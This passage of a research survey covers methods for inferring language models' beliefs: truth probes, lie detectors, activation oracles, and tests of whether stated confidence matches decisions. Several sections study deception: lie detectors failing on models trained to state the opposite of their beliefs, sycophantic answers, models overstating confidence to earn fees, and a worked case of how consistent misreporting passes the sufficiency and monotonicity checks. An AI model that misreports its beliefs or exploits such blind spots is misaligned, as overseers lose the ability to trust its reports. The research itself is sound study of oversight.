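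CCS is also a poor way to find degrees of belief, because the second term of its loss rewards certainty. If a model correctly puts a patient's risk at 0.3, the probe would ideally output 0.3 for the statement and 0.7 for its negation, which gives a loss of 0.09. Outputs of 0 and 1 would give a loss of zero.

### Whether the probe works out the answer itself

A probe that predicts the truth might be computing it from other information in the activations rather than reading a result that the network has already computed. The probe for city statements had 4,096 weights and 1,116 training examples. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so its score on the training data isn't evidence that the network represents the truth. Testing on new statements rules out pure memorization of sentences, but a flexible probe could still compute part of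 the answer itself.

One control is to fit the same kind of probe to the raw input, before the network has processed it. If this probe does nearly as well, the network has contributed little to the result. Another control is to give each city an arbitrary label and fit a probe to predict that label in new sentences. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them rather than read them from the network. Success on the real task by the same kind of probe is then weaker evidence about what the network represents.

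Comparing layers serves a similar purpose. For statements like "37 + 15 = 52", Poulis and colleagues got an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12 but strong results by layer 25. They used the same kind of probe and the same statements at both layers, so the improvement must have come from the network's computation between those layers.

Editing a model's internal state gives stronger evidence than probing alone. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), an early demonstration, trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves, and probes could decode from its activations which discs were where. When the researchers edited the activations to change the color of a disc in the decoded position, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board. If the probe had computed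 the position itself, instead of reading information the model used, the edits would not have changed the predictions this way.

A failed probe can also mislead, because the network may represent the information in a form the probe wasn't trained to detect. In early work on Othello, linear probes failed and nonlinear ones worked. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then showed that a linear probe was enough if it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

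### Truth and the features that accompany it

Even if the network has computed what the probe reads, it may only correlate with truth in the statements used to train the probe. Negation is the simplest test, because adding "not" reverses the truth of a sentence but keeps most of its words. Some probes do worse than guessing on negated sentences. Those that Levinstein and Herrmann trained without any negations correctly classified only 37% to 41% of negated scientific facts, while guessing would get 50%.

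Poulis and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, meaning they ranked almost every false sentence above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together, regardless of "not", would produce this result. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same data handled negation well. The network therefore seems to combine "not" with the rest of the sentence only after the early layers.

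This cannot fully explain the older result, because Levinstein and Herrmann took activations from the last nine of LLaMA 30B's 60 layers. Their statements were also more varied, and their probes were small neural networks rather than linear ones, so any of these differences could be the cause.

Sentences that combine several facts are another test. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements carried over to statements joined by "and" and, less well on some topics, to statements joined by "or". In the experiments by Poulis and colleagues, probes carried over to "and" but mostly failed on counting. Compare these statements:

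- "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille."
- "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

A model can judge a statement about a two-city list by checking two facts, but it has to count to judge one about a five-city list. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the first probe missed information that was there. The arithmetic results are less clear. Probes trained on problems with two operations had AUROCs below 0.65 on problems with three, but the researchers did not check whether these small models could solve such problems. If a model can't work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8), it may have no belief about the answer for the probe to find.

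The truth direction also depends on the instructions in the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each simple factual statement, the direction they found was almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Adding the question also helped probes trained on one-step arithmetic transfer to factual statements, raising their average AUROC from 0.96 to 1.0.

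In all these tests, the probe is applied to statements unlike those it was trained on, so a failure may come from the probe rather than the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, removed this ambiguity by training and testing new probes on each set of altered statements. They altered the statements with typos, negation, translation into French and Spanish, and a word order like Yoda's in *Star Wars*. They also measured how improbable the text was under the model, as a stand-in for how much it differed from the model's training data.

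For Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements, AUROC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became more improbable. It also fell on harder questions, on ten models from four families, and on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Replacing the probes with the probability that the model assigned to the word "true" did not prevent the drop, so the problem seems to lie at least partly in the model. A few typos can erase a belief, which means that it tracks the wording of a sentence as well as its truth.

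### Truth and what someone would say

A probe might also find a model's record of what people would say, which is the state that most resembles a belief. People write the labels for supervised probes, so their mistakes could lead a probe to track this record instead of the model's beliefs.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob, so that what Bob would say can differ from the truth. For example, Bob accepts 25 + 31 = 66 because he considers a sum correct when its first digit is one too high. He judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another by checking whether the second contains a word like "not" or "never". Training eight base models on each of 12 datasets produced 96 quirky models.

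A probe fitted to Alice's prompts could learn either what is true or what the model is about to output, because for Alice these are the same. On Bob's prompts they differ. Mallen and colleagues measured which one a probe followed as the share of a performance gap that it recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones, it still recovered 75%. With a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, that is an AUROC of about 0.79. Middle layers gave more reliable results than late ones.

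Probes trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts did not simply follow the model's output on Alice's prompts either. This suggests that a network can represent what a particular person would say even while it outputs something else. If the people who write the probe's training labels make the same mistakes as Bob, the probe could therefore track Bob's opinions rather than the truth.

CCS did poorly here, even though it needs no labels and so should be immune to such mistakes. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15% when trained on all the prompts together, which is closer to its intended use. The researchers also generated ten million probes with random weights, using labeled examples only to decide which end of each direction meant "true". Fairly good random probes were common, so a moderately good score from a probe trained without labels is weak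 evidence that the method has found anything.

These experiments favor probes in one respect, because each quirky model learned both the correct answers and Bob's, and used the name in the prompt to choose which to give. Training that rewarded a model only for repeating human errors would do less to encourage a separate representation of the truth.

### Conversations and lies

A belief also fails to track the truth if it changes when the facts haven't. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found such changes in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They fitted a probe to questions like "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each with a right and a wrong answer. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, then added up the differences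 across a set of questions. The total, which they call the margin, is positive if the probe separates the answers correctly and negative if it reverses them.

In a first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers. Within a few exchanges the margin turned negative, even for scientific questions that had not come up in the conversation. The probe may have been detecting which answer the conversation called for, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to its training data. The new probe gave correct readings whether or not the opposite-day rule applied.

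They then gave the model the script of a conversation in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The margin stayed about the same for general science but became negative for questions related to the conversation. This also happened with a conversation about whether the model was conscious, including when Gemma wrote its own side of it. A science fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

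The probe still worked on general science, so the meaning of its direction had not simply reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations adapt to a role the conversation calls for. If so, the model may be representing what is true for the character it is playing.

Probes trained to detect truth can also fail on lies. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, but they reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

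The first was sycophancy. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But the opinion of someone with a doctorate in mathematics is evidence about a mathematical question, and the model's belief may sometimes have changed. In those cases, a probe that classified the answer as sincere would have been correct.

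For the second kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because those statements went against what the user expected. A probe that detects truth would get these labels backward and score near 0, while a probe that detects whether a statement meets the user's expectations would score near 1. A result of 0.55 is not close to either score.

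A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But the labels in the dishonest-person data counted true statements as lies, so a probe that fits every dataset cannot simply be detecting whether statements are true. Ying and colleagues could also predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer from one domain to another by comparing the directions of the two domains' probes (R² = 0.98). This requires labels from the second domain, so it is of little help where nobody knows the answers.

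The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot seems to cause part of the separation between sycophancy and other falsehoods. Probes trained on factual, logical and other ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70B model before that training and 0.62 after it. In the 8B model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, after confirming the hidden beliefs in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models. The fourth detector, a judge that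 read the written reasoning, still did well, with 82% accuracy averaged over lies and honest answers, but that figure is partly due to choosing models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Models that describe activations in words

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. To use an oracle, researchers run the model under study on a prompt and record a list of activations v. They then give the oracle a question preceded by placeholder tokens, and add v to the oracle's own activations h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

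h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary language. It was trained on about a million examples. In some it had to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, in others it had to classify a text ("Is this statement true?"), and in the rest it had to predict the words before or after the recorded tokens.

One test used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on internal states. In another test, a model followed a hidden instruction that it had decoded from its prompt. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

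The concern that a probe works out the answer itself is much greater for an oracle, because an oracle is a complete language model. It could reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then answer from that text, a problem known as text inversion. It also starts as a copy of the model under study, so the two would agree on most facts even if the oracle ignored the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues controlled for this with facts that the oracle could not have learned in its own training. They trained a model on biographies of 100 invented people, gave it only the words "My name is" and one of the names, and asked the oracle about that person's favorite food, sport and so on. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So oracles do extract some information that is not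 in the prompt, though they miss most of it. The models trained on the biographies may account for some of the low scores, since they answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still names text inversion as a reason why oracles are hard to evaluate, and proposes using better training conversations and activations from several layers at once. Calibration is a separate problem. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often gave definite answers when they had little evidence. An oracle might correctly report that a model considers a patient at risk, but it cannot yet reliably report whether the model's estimate is 5% or 30%.

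## What reports and choices reveal about belief

Outside researchers often cannot record a model's internal states, because its developer does not give them access to the network. They have to infer the model's beliefs from its answers and decisions.

### One decision, several possible beliefs

Suppose a model declines to test a patient for a disease. It may believe the risk is 0.05 and treat a missed case as 9 times as bad as a needless test, which means it would test only if the risk were above 0.10. Or it may believe the risk is 0.15 and treat a missed case as 4 times as bad, which raises the threshold to 0.20. Both explanations fit the decision, so the decision alone doesn't show which belief the model has. Economists call this an identification problem.

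Decisions about more patients do not solve it. Let p be the model's belief and r the number of times worse it considers a miss than a needless test. The model tests when

r × p/(1 − p) > 1

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of disease. Only the product of r and the odds affects the decision, so a higher belief p can make up for a lower r. Suppose one model has r = 9 and another has r = 4. If the second model's odds are 2.25 times the first's for every patient, the models will test the same patients.

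The statistician Leonard Savage published the classic attempt to separate belief from preference in 1954. His method compares bets with the same prize, so that the value of the prize cancels out. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving $100 if a particular patient is ill and holding a lottery ticket with a 15% chance of $100. Whatever $100 is worth to them, their probability of illness seems to be 0.15. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one probability distribution accounts for them in this way.

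But the prize cancels out only if it is worth the same whether or not the patient is ill. Someone betting on their own health may value money less when sick. If they value it half as much, the same indifference implies a belief of 0.26. This is the problem of state-dependent utility, and Savage's axioms do not rule out every form of it.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, point out that Savage's probability is unique only once we choose what counts as a constant outcome. Suppose a dollar will be worth 100 yen if a party wins an election and 125 yen if it loses, and a trader is indifferent between receiving $1 only if the party wins and receiving $1 only if it loses. If a dollar is the constant outcome, the trader's probability of a win is 0.5. The trader is also indifferent between 100 yen after a win and 125 yen after a loss, so if a yen is the constant outcome,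 the probability is 0.56. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give axioms for preferences in which utility depends on events. These axioms don't determine a unique probability, so the paper adds an economic argument for selecting one.

Medical screening is a difficult case of this kind because a missed illness can happen only to a sick patient and a needless test only to a healthy one. Neither outcome can therefore serve as a prize that is the same in both situations. Researchers can offer a model bets in points instead, but they then have to assume that points have value for the model, and the same value whether or not the patient is ill.

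### Agents that make mistakes

Savage's method also requires the agent to be rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that requirement. It describes a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which contains all of the person's biases and turns the reward function into behavior. An observer who knows what the person would do in every situation still cannot work out the reward function, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same behavior.

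The usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation does not resolve this ambiguity. A model that tests most sick patients and few healthy ones may want to detect disease and be good at it. It may instead want to miss as many cases as possible but always pick the worst action for that goal. Or it may have no preferences and follow a fixed rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. The fixed rule with no preferences is among the simplest descriptions. A realistic description of a person is longer because it has to include their biases. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so a model with the goal of detecting disease is about as simple as one with the goal of missing it.

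Part of the argument is informal, because program length depends on the programming language and the result holds only for languages that are reasonable in some sense. The conclusion is that observers need assumptions about goals or planners that they can't get from behavior. People make such assumptions all the time. They often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which they couldn't do without shared assumptions about what people want. An experimenter also makes such an assumption when they tell a language model that the penalty for a miss is 9 and then treat 9 as the penalty the model itself assigns to a miss.

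### Beliefs that past behavior does not reveal

Even an observer who knows what an agent wants and that it chooses well may be unable to determine some of its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that maximizes a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment. They ask what an observer can conclude about the agent's choices in a new environment.

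In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure also affects how well patients do, and 40% of them have good blood pressure. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment works for patients with good and with poor blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows two sets of beliefs that fit the training data equally well:

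| Beliefs | Treatment | Success if blood pressure was already good (40% of patients) | Success if the drug made it good (60% of patients) | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | A | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| First set | B | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Second set | A | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Second set | B | 100% | 0% | 40% |

A system with the first set of beliefs will choose B, and one with the second set will choose A. Both have the same beliefs about patients whose blood pressure was already good, because the training data cover those patients. But nobody has seen what happens to the other 60% when a drug improves their blood pressure.

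Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. In this example, the observer compares B's worst possible result, in which every unseen patient does badly, with A's best, in which every unseen patient does well. B succeeds for at least 40% of patients and A for at most 80%, so the observer cannot rule out A. The observer cannot rule out B either, because B could succeed for 100% of patients and A for only 20%. If 90% of patients had good blood pressure in training, the unseen group would be much smaller and the observer might be able to rule out one of the choices.

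Bellot and colleagues also show that observers cannot infer from behavior alone whether a system believes its decisions are fair or harmful. An observer could ask the system, but would need a way to check the answer.

### Bets and stated confidence

One way to check a model's stated belief is to see whether the model will bet on it. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) recommends bet size as a measure of confidence because it is a number and avoids vague phrases like "I'm not entirely sure". This measure works only if the model's bets depend on what it believes.

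In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared seven models' bets with their stated confidence. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open models, and all seven are well behind the leading models of 2026. The researchers avoided the identification problem by telling the models which utility function to maximize.

In the first test, each model had $100 to bet on a fair coin, at market odds that implied a 25% chance of heads. At those odds, $1 on heads returns $4 half the time, or $2 on average, so a bettor who wants to maximize expected money should stake everything on heads. With logarithmic utility, which makes each extra dollar worth less than the one before, the best stake is a third of the money. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got every bet exactly right, and only Gemma 2 9B ever bet on the wrong side.

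The main experiment used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers asked for each model's confidence in an event, then separately asked it to bet at the market's odds. In every setting, at most 79% of a model's bets were on the side that its confidence favored, and some strong models, including the GPT models, bet on the other side more often than not. The directions of a model's bets under the two utility functions had a correlation of about 90%, so the bets weren't random.

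Some of these models may have misunderstood what makes a bet good. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet against it if the market implies 80%, because a bet on the event is overpriced. A model that simply backs the more likely outcome would bet on the event. It would still be using its belief, but badly. The coin toss couldn't reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. Alternatively, the odds may have changed the models' beliefs, since the models had not seen any odds when they stated their confidence.

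Pal and colleagues ran two more experiments that required no assumption about utility. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Models may differ in how unsure they have to be before they search, but any model that acts on its confidence should search less often as its confidence rises. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that it always did. The correlation was moderately positive for most models and close to 0 for a few combinations of model and measure.

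In the other experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A model that acts on its confidence should defend the answers it is sure of and give up the others more readily. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models. Across all the experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with task performance but only 0.17 with calibration. These figures are rough because they come from seven models, but they give no reason to expect a well-calibrated model to act on its confidence.

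*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) later found similar failures when it let models decline to answer and penalized wrong answers. For instance, if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and no answer earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when penalties were high. They would have lost much less by using that confidence to decide when to answer.

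Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 frontier models about unpredictable market movements. As the prompts included more professional-looking evidence, the share of answers that committed to a direction rose from 6.5% to 54.0%. Invented figures had about the same effect as real ones. The models' stated probabilities hardly changed. Aggarwal concludes that the models' mechanism for deciding whether to act is at fault. But a prompt full of market data may also suggest that the user wants a definite prediction, which would change the model's preferences and lower its threshold for committing. The experiment shows that something other than the stated probability affected the choices, but not what it was.

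### Testing a report without assuming preferences

Yamin and colleagues found a way to test reported beliefs without assuming any particular utility function. They ask whether an approximately rational agent could hold the reported belief and still make the choices that the model makes. Their agent assigns each action a a probability q(a), and chooses these probabilities to maximize

Σ q(a) × EU(a) − C(q)

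EU(a) is the action's expected utility, and C is a penalty that allows for imperfect choice. Without the penalty, the agent would always take the best action. With one form of C, the agent chooses better actions more often but still sometimes chooses worse ones. Another form keeps the agent close to a default way of acting, much as developers often train chatbots to earn rewards while staying close to an earlier version of the model.

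If an agent's reports are its real beliefs, they must pass a sufficiency test, meaning that an observer who knows the report should learn nothing more about the truth from the agent's action. Suppose a model reports a 20% risk of illness for each of 100 patients and tests 50 of them. If 15 of the tested patients and 5 of the untested ones are ill, the rates are 30% and 10%, so the reports fail the test. An agent that really believed the risk was 20% for every patient could choose at random which ones to test, but those choices would not separate the sick from the healthy. The model must therefore have used information that it left out of its reports.

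The reports in this example are perfectly calibrated, since 20 of the 100 patients are ill. Calibration therefore does not guarantee sufficiency. The size of the costs does not matter, because any fixed cost ratio applies equally to all 100 patients.

The test assumes that the agent's utility depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model considers it worse to miss the disease in an older patient. If older patients are also more often ill, its decisions will carry information about illness even if its reports are sincere and complete. Yamin and colleagues exclude such preferences because, without some restriction, one could invent a preference to explain any choice. They count anything in the model's decisions that predicts illness as part of its belief.

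A model could also fail the sufficiency test because its reports vary randomly, even if it isn't hiding anything. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that stating a belief would not influence the choice. When they repeated the same question, the models' answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If a report is a noisy reading of the model's belief and the decision comes from a separate reading, the two together will predict the truth better than the report alone.

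The other requirement, monotonicity, means that choice probabilities move in a consistent direction as the reported risk rises. If the only actions are to test or not to test, the share of patients tested must not fall as the reported risk rises. Yamin and colleagues cannot require this consistency for every action, because they gave models three options: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide. A sensible model might decline most often at intermediate risks, so its share of declined cases would rise and then fall.

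They instead look for scores between 0 and 1 that express how much better each action is when the patient is ill. Suppose ruling out the condition scores 0, declining 0.5 and diagnosing 1:

| Reported risk | Rules out | Declines | Diagnoses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.9 |

The average score rises at each step, so these choices pass. The researchers search for the scores that make the smallest step as large as possible. The size of that step is called the margin, and here it is 0.4. A negative margin means no set of scores makes the choices consistent.

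### How the models did

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout in four medical settings: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the others came from probability models built by an expert in pediatric medicine. They used 200 cases in each setting and asked every question five times.

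All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the sufficiency test. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers predicted whether each patient had the condition, first from the model's report and then from the report and the action together. The table shows how far adding the action reduced the squared error of the predictions, averaged over the four settings, with 95% confidence intervals:

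| Model | Reduction in error | Average monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3% to 8.5%) | 0.063 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2% to 13.5%) | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8% to 15.1%) | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1% to 24.3%) | 0.074 |

Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models, which is fair for the averages, but they differed a lot between settings. The models' actions reduced the error by an average of 2.1% for fever, 5.2% for crying, 7.7% for diabetes and 16.3% for heart disease. For heart disease, the reduction was 22.4% for DeepSeek R1 and 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. A doctor relying on the reported risk of heart disease would therefore miss a fair amount of what these models had used to decide.

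The models did better on monotonicity. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted in a consistent direction as the reported risk rose. In 6 more, the data were compatible with choices that did not always shift but never reversed. Only Llama's choices about fever violated the condition, and only slightly. Llama also had by far the largest margin for crying infants, 0.27, but adding its actions in that case still reduced the error by 11%. A model's reports can therefore be closely related to its choices and still leave out much of the information it has.

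The researchers also told the models that they would score the reported probabilities with the Brier score, which favors sincere answers. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's reports about as much as asking the same question again did. Llama's reports changed by about 0.22, roughly twice their usual variation, so its ordinary reports are a less stable guide to anything it might believe.

### Why a false report can pass

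A model that chooses reports and actions at random passes the sufficiency test, because neither is related to the patient. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require monotonicity. They prove that a model passes both tests exactly when some approximately rational agent could sincerely hold the reported beliefs and produce the same data, though the model need not be that agent.

Suppose a model believes that its patients have risks of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, but reports 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20. It orders a medical test for every patient whose risk it believes is at least 0.30. Each report corresponds to exactly one belief, so the decision adds no information among patients with the same report. The model also orders the test more often as the reports rise. It therefore passes both checks, even though every report understates the risk it believes the patient has.

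The identification problem arises here too. An observer who believed these reports would put the model's threshold between 0.02 and 0.05 and conclude that the model treats a miss as 19 to 49 times as bad as a needless test. Its actual threshold is between 0.10 and 0.30, a ratio of between 2.3 and 9. Comparing the reports with the true rates of disease could show that the reports are too low, but a model that sincerely underestimated every risk would give the same reports.

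There is evidence that models misreport their confidence when they gain from it. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), experimenters told a model its true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not come from a mistaken self-assessment. The model then signaled high or low confidence to a user, who decided whether to pay it a fee to do the task. The model signaled high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks. The figure was 72% in situations where game theory predicted that an agent would always do so. A model earns no such fee for answering a question about a patient's risk, but training may still have rewarded some answers more than others.

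### One hidden number for sixteen answers

Yamin and colleagues treat a report as something that may be the belief itself, while Smolin and Wilder treat it as one noisy measurement of a belief. In Smolin and Wilder's test of interpretationism, the belief is a hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. Of the 16 responses that depend on z in each case, one is a numerical probability, two are choices among ranges or ratings of likelihood, and 13 are yes-or-no decisions.

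A single number could in principle encode any set of 16 responses if the rules for reading it were complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder therefore use very simple rules. The reported probability varies around z, and the chance of a "yes" decision is

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x))

The researchers estimate α and β separately for each kind of decision, and require β to be positive so that a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. A large β means the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes" around one threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.10 and a belief of 0.15, a β of 3 gives an 80% chance of "yes", while a β of 0.5 gives 56%. The most capable models came closest to a sharp threshold.

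Smolin and Wilder tested the approach by fitting these rules on some of the cases in each domain and using them on others. They inferred z from the three probability judgments to predict all 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the judgments. The ranking success of 80% to 95% mentioned earlier for highly capable models is the concordance in this test, 0.8 to 0.95. The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' responses.

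These predictions could rely on habits specific to one kind of question. In a harder test, the researchers inferred the rules from two domains and predicted decisions in the third, or left out one way of phrasing the decision and predicted the answers to it. AUROC stayed close to 1 for the best models. Weaker models became much less predictable, so an observer would need examples of each kind of decision to predict their choices.

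For the best models, the numerical probability alone predicted decisions almost as well as all the other responses together, with over 90% of their improvement over guessing. If the other responses had a concordance of 0.90, for example, and guessing had 0.50, the probability alone would have at least 0.86. Asking for a probability directly is therefore a good way to measure what drives a capable model's decisions in these settings, but it is considerably worse for weaker models.

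The experiment is also relevant to the identification problem, because the researchers stated the costs and varied them. They used cost ratios, equivalent bets, and prompts that directly stated the probability above which to act. A model that accepts a cost ratio of 9 should start testing at a belief of 0.10. If it starts at 0.20, it may be treating a miss as only 4 times as bad as an unnecessary test, or its reports may be higher than the beliefs it acts on.

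Smolin and Wilder report these estimated thresholds for three models. Those of GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model, were closest to the thresholds in the instructions. Those of the weaker models, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, were further away and depended on the wording. The weaker models often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Risk aversion could explain this, since a bet involves a possible loss.

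If a model gives an event a 60% probability but rejects a bet on it that pays 2 to 1, its responses look incoherent, because the bet is favorable at any probability above one third. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even weaker models may have degrees of belief that affect all their responses but don't take the form of probabilities. The model might produce both the "60%" and the "no" from the same internal degree of belief, without using the 60% figure to evaluate the bet.

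Agreement among a strong model's reports, its decisions and the stated costs is better evidence of its beliefs than any one of them alone. But the scale of z comes from the reported probabilities, so the method cannot reveal the true belief of a model that misreports consistently. Such a model could hide a different belief by reporting a probability of 0.05 and also deciding as if it believed 0.05.

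Smolin and Wilder also ran a version of the sufficiency test to check whether decisions still predicted the truth once z was known. For highly capable models, the remaining connection between decisions and the truth was below 5% on their measure. This is smaller than some of the discrepancies Yamin and colleagues found, as expected if noise in single reports caused part of those discrepancies. The comparison is imperfect because the models and tasks differ, and because Smolin and Wilder inferred z from all 16 responses, including the decisions they were testing.

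Some of the noise comes from the models' reasoning, which accounted for about half of the variation in stated probabilities within a case. A decision from one conversation may therefore seem to contradict a report from another even when each fits its own reasoning. Smolin and Wilder measured this only in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and the proportion may differ in stronger models.

Someone who doubts that language models have beliefs can accept nearly all of this. A weather app may use one number to display the chance of rain, recommend an umbrella and warn against a picnic. Its outputs are coherent and predictable from that number, but few people would say the app believes it will rain. The skeptic can view language models the same way and still agree that a capable model's stated probability is a good guide to its decisions, that weaker models need more checking, and that developers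 can use a mismatch between report and decision to find faults.

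## Comparing decoded beliefs with choices

A model that consistently misreports a belief, and makes decisions that fit the report, gives the same answers as a model that is mistaken. Decoding beliefs from internal states provides a separate check because it doesn't rely on what the model reports. Researchers can decode a belief around the time of a decision and check whether the decision was a good one given that belief. They also need to estimate what the model values, because whether a decision is good depends on both beliefs and values.

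### A maze with a key and a door

Okcu and colleagues made this comparison for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Their maze is a 9×9 grid printed as text, with 39 cells that the character can enter. A locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the character has to fetch a key first. On every turn, the prompt shows the whole grid and whether the character has the key, but no earlier turns. The model writes out its reasoning and then moves the character left, right, up or down. A move into a wall or the locked door leaves the character where it is.

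The position, key and door can combine into 142 possible states. A simple planning program can find the best moves in each state, so the researchers always knew both the true state and the right choice. They took the design from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which compared agents' moves with the shortest path to the goal.

The researchers collected 200 runs through the maze, with 3,194 decisions. For each decision, they also made the model pick a move from the prompt without any reasoning. They then fitted one set of probes to the last three tokens of the prompt and another to the last three tokens of the reasoning. Separate probes gave probabilities for the position, the key and the door, and the researchers multiplied these to get a probability for each state. For instance, if the probes give 0.5 to a cell, 0.9 to having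 the key and 0.8 to the door being locked, that state gets 0.36. Finally, they rescaled the probabilities of the 142 possible states to add up to one.

### Inferring values from moves

Okcu and colleagues estimated what the model values using inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain the model's behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead searches for behavior that earns a given reward.

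Their version looks one step ahead. It gives each state s a value g(s) and assumes that the model tends to make moves that lead to more valuable states. If s_a is the state that move a leads to, the probability of choosing a is

P(a) = exp(g(s_a)) / Σ exp(g(s_b)), with the sum over all four moves b

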